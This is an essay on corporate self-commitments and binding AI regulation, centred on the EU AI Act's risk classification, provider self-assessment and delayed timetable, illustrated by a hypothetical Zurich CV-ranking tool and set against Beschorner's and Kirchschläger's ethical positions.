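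If lenders behave like commodity traders, they will listen first to their banks, their regulators and the customers they have accepted. This is not encouraging for loan applicants whom an algorithm rejects, because they are neither customers nor investors.

Software is easier for outsiders to check than a mine because they can test it remotely. A company that promises to allow such tests gives up more control than one that promises fairness. For example, a consumer group could submit 2,000 invented applications to a lender that had agreed to the test. The applications would be alike except that half would give an address in a rich district and half an address in a poor one. If the lender approved 62 percent of the first group and 54 percent of the second, chance alone would rarely produce that eight-point gap, which is more than three times its standard error of about 2.2 points. The test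 would not show whether the difference was justified, but it would give the lender a specific result to explain.

Singapore's government issued a voluntary framework for AI in 2019 that leaves companies a good deal of freedom. In November 2023 Beschorner and his St. Gallen colleague Miriam Meckel took 16 master's students there. The students questioned a Google policy manager, the founder of a start-up that detects payment fraud, and a minister of state. Beschorner called the city an AI laboratory with ambitions to lead the world, and attributed this to its very liberal economy. He and Meckel said afterwards that much in AI regulation was still in flux and that many ethical questions about AI needed discussion.

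### Two invented promises by AI developers

Companies that develop AI models are harder cases than a retailer, as two invented examples illustrate. In the first, several such companies jointly pledge to let outsiders test their models where appropriate and to warn each other of serious incidents.

The testing promise is weak because a company that decides for itself when outside testing is appropriate can refuse it whenever it would be expensive or embarrassing, which is when testing would reveal something about the company. The promise to alert rivals to serious incidents is worth more, because an alert gives them an argument against the company's own product and so could hurt the company. An alert also gives other people a reason to ask questions. But without a shared threshold for "serious", a company can still keep an awkward incident to itself.

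Suppose one developer, acting alone, promises to wait two months before training its next model and to spend that time improving security. This promise is more definite, and it requires the developer to give something up from the first day.

The developer may also gain a reputation for caution, but by Beschorner and Scholz's standard that would not count against it. The benefit to everyone else is less clear. If a rival is only a week behind and keeps going, any dangerous capabilities of the new model arrive one week later, not two months later.

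That is a stronger form of the retailer's competition objection. A retailer that audits alone still protects its own applicants, but a company that alone delays a dangerous technology protects people only to the extent that its rivals wait too. However, if the developer uses the two months to make its next model harder to steal, that security gain does not depend on its rivals.

The developer named a period, so outsiders can later ask whether it waited that long, but they cannot judge whether the security work was good enough unless the developer lets someone inspect it.

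## The EU AI Act and the case for binding rules, from 2023

A law can force a company to let outsiders inspect its work, whatever the company has promised. The European Commission proposed such a law for AI in 2021. In *„Artificial Intelligence Act“ der EU*, Beschorner (2023) commented on the draft law for *CSR Magazin* on 15 June 2023, five days before his six theses on CDR appeared. The rest of the title translates as "for risks and side effects, ask your AI company". It adapts a notice in German medicine advertisements, replacing the doctor or pharmacist, who did not make the drug and can advise against it, with the company that made the AI.

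The comment opens by describing the draft, in which the Commission wanted to ban AI in certain areas, such as real-time biometric identification, if it posed "signifikante Risiken" (significant risks) to health, safety or fundamental rights. For everything else, the draft used a "Risiko-Methodik", a method of grading the dangers and attaching different duties to each grade. At the lower end, chatbots would have to identify themselves as machines. Beschorner puts the "self" in "self-identification" in quotation marks, which fits his view that algorithms do not decide anything.

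Parliament had adopted its own version of the law the day before. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) published a consolidated German text of that version. It added duties for providers of foundation models, the large models on which chatbots run. Parliament also wanted organizations that use high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The final AI Act of 2024 includes both ideas, the second in a much reduced form.

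Everything Beschorner described did too, though the ban on real-time biometric identification has large exceptions. It covers police use in public places, but the police may still search a crowd for an abducted person or a suspect in certain serious crimes, normally with prior approval from a court or an independent authority. Plattform Lernende Systeme (2024), a German expert network, counts the gaps in this ban among the Act's problems. The moderator of a Science Media Center press briefing (2024) noted that negotiators had weakened some of the limits on facial recognition after announcing their deal in December 2023.

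Member states cannot freely fill such gaps themselves. According to the Act's recitals, reproduced by the Universität Potsdam (2025), the law guarantees free trade in AI goods and services across the EU, and states may restrict AI only where the Act expressly allows it. The Act does allow them to give employees stronger protection.

### Who classifies a system and who checks it

The title of Beschorner's comment suggests a useful test of the final law, which is whom people can ask besides the company. The Act places most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The provider also classifies the system as high-risk or not. A system is high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs outside approval, such as many medical devices, or if its purpose falls within one of eight listed areas, which include hiring, education, credit scoring and policing.

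A provider in a listed area can still conclude that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares work for a human. The provider must then write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. It cannot use this exemption if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop the registration requirement. That would have made wrong exemptions much harder to find. The member states' governments wanted to keep the requirement.

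Providers may be unsure how to classify a system, or may choose the reading that suits them. appliedAI (2023), a German initiative that promotes AI in business, sorted a sample of companies' AI systems using the Commission's draft and the state of debate in Parliament in early 2022. It classified 19 percent as high-risk and 41 percent as low-risk, and could not place 39 percent. Out of 100 such systems, 19 would face the strict duties if providers resolved every doubt in their own favour, compared with 58 if they resolved every doubt the other way. appliedAI itself worried that the uncertainty slows investment. The rule on profiling, which came later, settles some of these cases.

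Once a system counts as high-risk, somebody has to check before its sale that it meets the requirements. A one-page summary of the draft, BRZ's *AI-ACT* (2023), from Austria's federal computing centre, shows an internal check where harmonised standards exist and an outside body where they do not. In the final law this distinction matters only for biometric systems:

| High-risk system | Who checks it before sale |
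|---|---|
| Software for hiring, education or credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric system that fully follows harmonised standards | The provider or an outside body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system without such standards, or only partly following them | An outside body |
| AI in a medical device or similar product | Whoever checks the product under existing law, often an outside body |

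Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards organizations write at the Commission's request, and experts from industry do much of the writing. A company can therefore help write the standard it later checks itself against.

Letting companies test their own AI systems looks odd in a law about fundamental rights, but less so in a law about products. BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, describes the AI Act as mainly product-safety law, and manufacturers of many toys and machines also test their own goods before they attach the CE mark. But a toy's faults tend to be noticed, as when a child swallows a loose part and the parents complain, whereas a rejected job applicant seldom learns that software ranked them too low.

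Business associations had asked for something similar. They wanted companies to assess the risks of high-risk AI themselves beforehand and authorities to enforce the law afterwards, according to a question for a Bundestag hearing that Geuter (2022) answered in *EU-Verordnung zu Künstlicher Intelligenz unter Einbeziehung von Wettbewerbsfähigkeit im Bereich Künstliche Intelligenz*. They largely got this for hiring software. The enforcement does have force, but an authority first has to suspect a problem. It can then demand the provider's files, test the system, reclassify it and take it off the market. The fine for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

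### One hiring tool

Suppose a software firm in Zurich sells German employers a program that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. The Act covers the firm even though it is based in Switzerland, because the Act applies to any company that offers AI systems in the EU.

The firm first has to check whether the Act bans what the program does. Ranking CVs is allowed, but adding a video interview and scoring how enthusiastic the applicant sounded would fall under the ban on inferring emotions at work. The firm then has to classify the program. Hiring is on the list of high-risk uses, and the firm cannot claim the exemption because the program evaluates people's personal characteristics. A program that only converted CVs into a common format would probably be exempt.

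The firm now has to manage risks, examine its training data for bias, keep technical documentation, build in logging and design the program so that a person can oversee it. It checks its own compliance, signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the program, all without involving an outside body.

Suppose the firm's test shows that the program shortlists 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women with comparable qualifications. The Act requires the firm to look for bias that could lead to illegal discrimination and to reduce it, but sets no numerical limit on the gap. American authorities have long used a rule of thumb under which the program would just pass, because 24 is four fifths of 30. A stricter engineer would consider a six-point gap too large. The firm's staff decide which standard to apply, and the firm loses sales if the stricter one delays the launch.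 This is the clearest case in the Act of people having to rely on an AI company for an answer about side effects.

The employer is the "deployer", the second main role described in *FAQ on the AI Act*, a Swiss lawyer's guide (Vasella, 2024). It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to someone competent, and tell applicants that it is using the program. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain what part the program played in the decision. This partly meets Beschorner's demand that organizations give reasons, because the applicant has someone other than the manufacturer to ask.

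The Act includes a warning about automation bias in the people who oversee a system. Its duties for providers also cover people who are not "in the loop", such as whoever chose the training data. On this point the law is more specific than the 2021 paper on the human outside the code, where no tasks are assigned.

The final text falls furthest short of Parliament's version on the assessment of effects on fundamental rights. Public bodies and companies that score customers' creditworthiness must carry out this assessment, but private employers need not. However, a small employer that uses a general chatbot instead of the special program to rank CVs may become a provider itself, with all the duties of the Zurich firm, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. Many employers probably don't know this.

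### What applies in December 2026

The Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its duties start at different times. Taylor Wessing (2025) gives the original timetable. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties in a package called the Digital Omnibus, and in the spring of 2026 Parliament and the member states' governments backed fixed later dates.

| Duties | Date in the 2024 law | Later date backed in 2026 |
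|---|---|---|
| Bans; staff who work with AI must understand it | 2 February 2025 | none |
| General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | 2 August 2025 | none |
| Chatbots must identify themselves as machines | 2 August 2026 | none |
| High-risk systems in listed areas, including hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

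Under the later dates, the Zurich firm can sell its ranking program in December 2026 without completing the checks described above. A delay takes legal effect only through an amending regulation, so the original date would still bind a provider that relied on the proposal alone. Data protection and equal-treatment law apply to the program in either case.

Taylor Wessing reports that several technology associations, start-ups and investors called for a temporary suspension of the Act in June 2025, mainly because important definitions and technical rules had appeared so late. The Commission refused, but five months later proposed its delay. The complaint was reasonable, since a small provider can hardly build to a standard that does not exist. But the applicants whom the program ranks, who had no comparable lobby, go sixteen more months without the protection.

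The law is further along for large models. Their providers must document them, have a copyright policy and summarise the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026. Part of what the previous section treated as a pledge between developers is now a legal duty for them.

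Providers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Meta declined to sign and has to show its compliance by other means. This kind of self-commitment is more useful than most in the German debate, because a company that refuses to sign the code or breaks it is still bound by the law.

### Companies as political actors

Such influence over laws raises the question of what companies owe the lawmaking process. Beschorner and Scholz (2024) discussed companies' political role in *Unternehmen als politische Akteure*, an essay prompted by right-wing extremism and published in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* on 31 January 2024. According to TU Dresden's *Article by Thomas Beschorner and Markus Scholz in the FAZ* (2024), the essay takes a clear position on whether companies should publicly oppose extremism, support diversity and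 openness, and act on what they say. A later notice, TU Dresden's *IHI professor calls on companies to position themselves in favor of the* (2024), makes clear that the answer is yes. Neither summary mentions technology.

Three weeks later the two published a piece in *Handelsblatt* in which they asked companies to consider their responsibility for defending liberal democracy and suggested a strategy for doing so, according to TU Dresden's *Guest article by Markus Scholz and Thomas Beschorner in Handelsblatt* (2024). *Kammerspiele*, a study of German chambers of commerce by Beschorner, Herrmann and Scholz, gives the reasons more fully. Extremists may damage companies' competitiveness and Germany's reputation, and they also threaten the democratic order and with it the social market economy. The first reason is a business case, which Beschorner usually distrusts, but the second would hold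 even for a company that expected to do well under an extremist government.

In these texts, companies have a duty to the democratic order in which laws are made, beyond obeying the laws. This duty does not by itself require them to support good rules for AI, and a company could sincerely defend democracy while lobbying against the AI Act. Beschorner's conditions for an exchange of reasons would at least distinguish some lobbying from the rest. An association that says publicly that the standards are late gives a reason others can check, whereas a provider that privately asks officials to remove the public register of exemptions is trying to take away the means of checking. On this reading, Beschorner is close to Ingo Pies, who also expects companies to work for better rules, though Pies bases this on their interest in escaping a dilemma they share with competitors.

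Beschorner has not applied the argument to generative AI in the press pieces that the University of St. Gallen lists for his institute. The one title there on AI in teaching, *AI and Higher Education* (2023), is by Thomas Bieger and Martin Kolmar. Beschorner did co-write *Unternehmen in der Demokratie* (Diermeier, Vollmer and colleagues, 2026), a Bertelsmann Stiftung study on companies and democracy that is labelled as written with the assistance of ChatGPT. Its six named authors are responsible for the text, which is consistent with his 2021 paper.

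### Kirchschläger's UN agency

Peter G. Kirchschläger, a theologian and ethicist at the University of Lucerne, goes considerably further and accuses multinational technology groups of "ethics washing" in *Ethiker Kirchschläger*, an interview published by the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress on 6 November 2026. He says they earn a great deal from users' data without taking responsibility for environmental damage, human rights violations or addiction, and often break well-publicised promises to protect children. He cites internal discussions at Meta that became public, which he believes show that the company knew its platforms harmed young people and did not change course.

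He therefore considers voluntary commitments insufficient. He wants binding global rules based on human rights. He also wants an International Agency for Data-Based Systems at the UN, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could check compliance and punish violations.

Kirchschläger told Kromp (2026), in *Peter G. Kirchschläger*, that digital systems face no approval process of the kind that is normal for everything "from yoghurt to pharmaceuticals". The comparison with medicines, which also appears in the title of Beschorner's comment, is a good one, because a drug company has to convince an authority before it sells anything, while the Zurich firm only has to do its own assessment. Yoghurt fits less well. EU authorities approve and inspect the dairy, but it does not need permission for each new yoghurt. The AI Act treats hiring software somewhat like yoghurt, except that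 the producer needs no approval either. Kirchschläger's statement is also too sweeping, since the Act does require an outside check for some biometric systems and medical devices.

Kirchschläger and Beschorner agree, for different reasons, that a machine cannot be responsible. Kirchschläger bases responsibility on freedom, which technical systems lack, while Beschorner assigns it to the people and organizations that others can ask for reasons. The difference matters when nobody understands how a system reached its result. Kirchschläger regards explainability as a precondition for accountability and legal protection, so an employer that cannot explain a ranking has a problem with the software itself. On Beschorner's account, the employer could still answer for using a program it did not understand, though it would struggle to give a good reason.

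Human rights also give Kirchschläger the fixed content that critics say Beschorner's cultural business ethics lacks. They rule out some practices without dialogue. They are less decisive in the hiring example, where the firm may need data on applicants' ethnic origin to find out whether its program discriminates, but collecting the data intrudes on applicants' privacy. The AI Act allows this only if it is strictly necessary and under safeguards, a compromise between the rights to non-discrimination and privacy that had to be negotiated.

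The proposed agency has a practical weakness because it is modelled on the IAEA. The IAEA monitors nuclear material, which is scarce and which inspectors can weigh, whereas anyone with an AI model's files can copy it. The IAEA also cannot fine a company or close a plant. It reports a state's violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, home to the companies Kirchschläger accuses, each have a veto. An agency that could punish those companies would need powers the IAEA has never had.

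A more modest treaty already exists: the Council of Europe's convention on AI, adopted in May 2024. According to the Universität Zürich, it is legally binding and centres on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its principles are general and leave states a lot of room in how they apply them. According to BAKOM's analysis for Switzerland, following the EU's AI Act would take more detailed legislation. A country could therefore join the convention without requiring the Zurich firm's program to be checked before sale.
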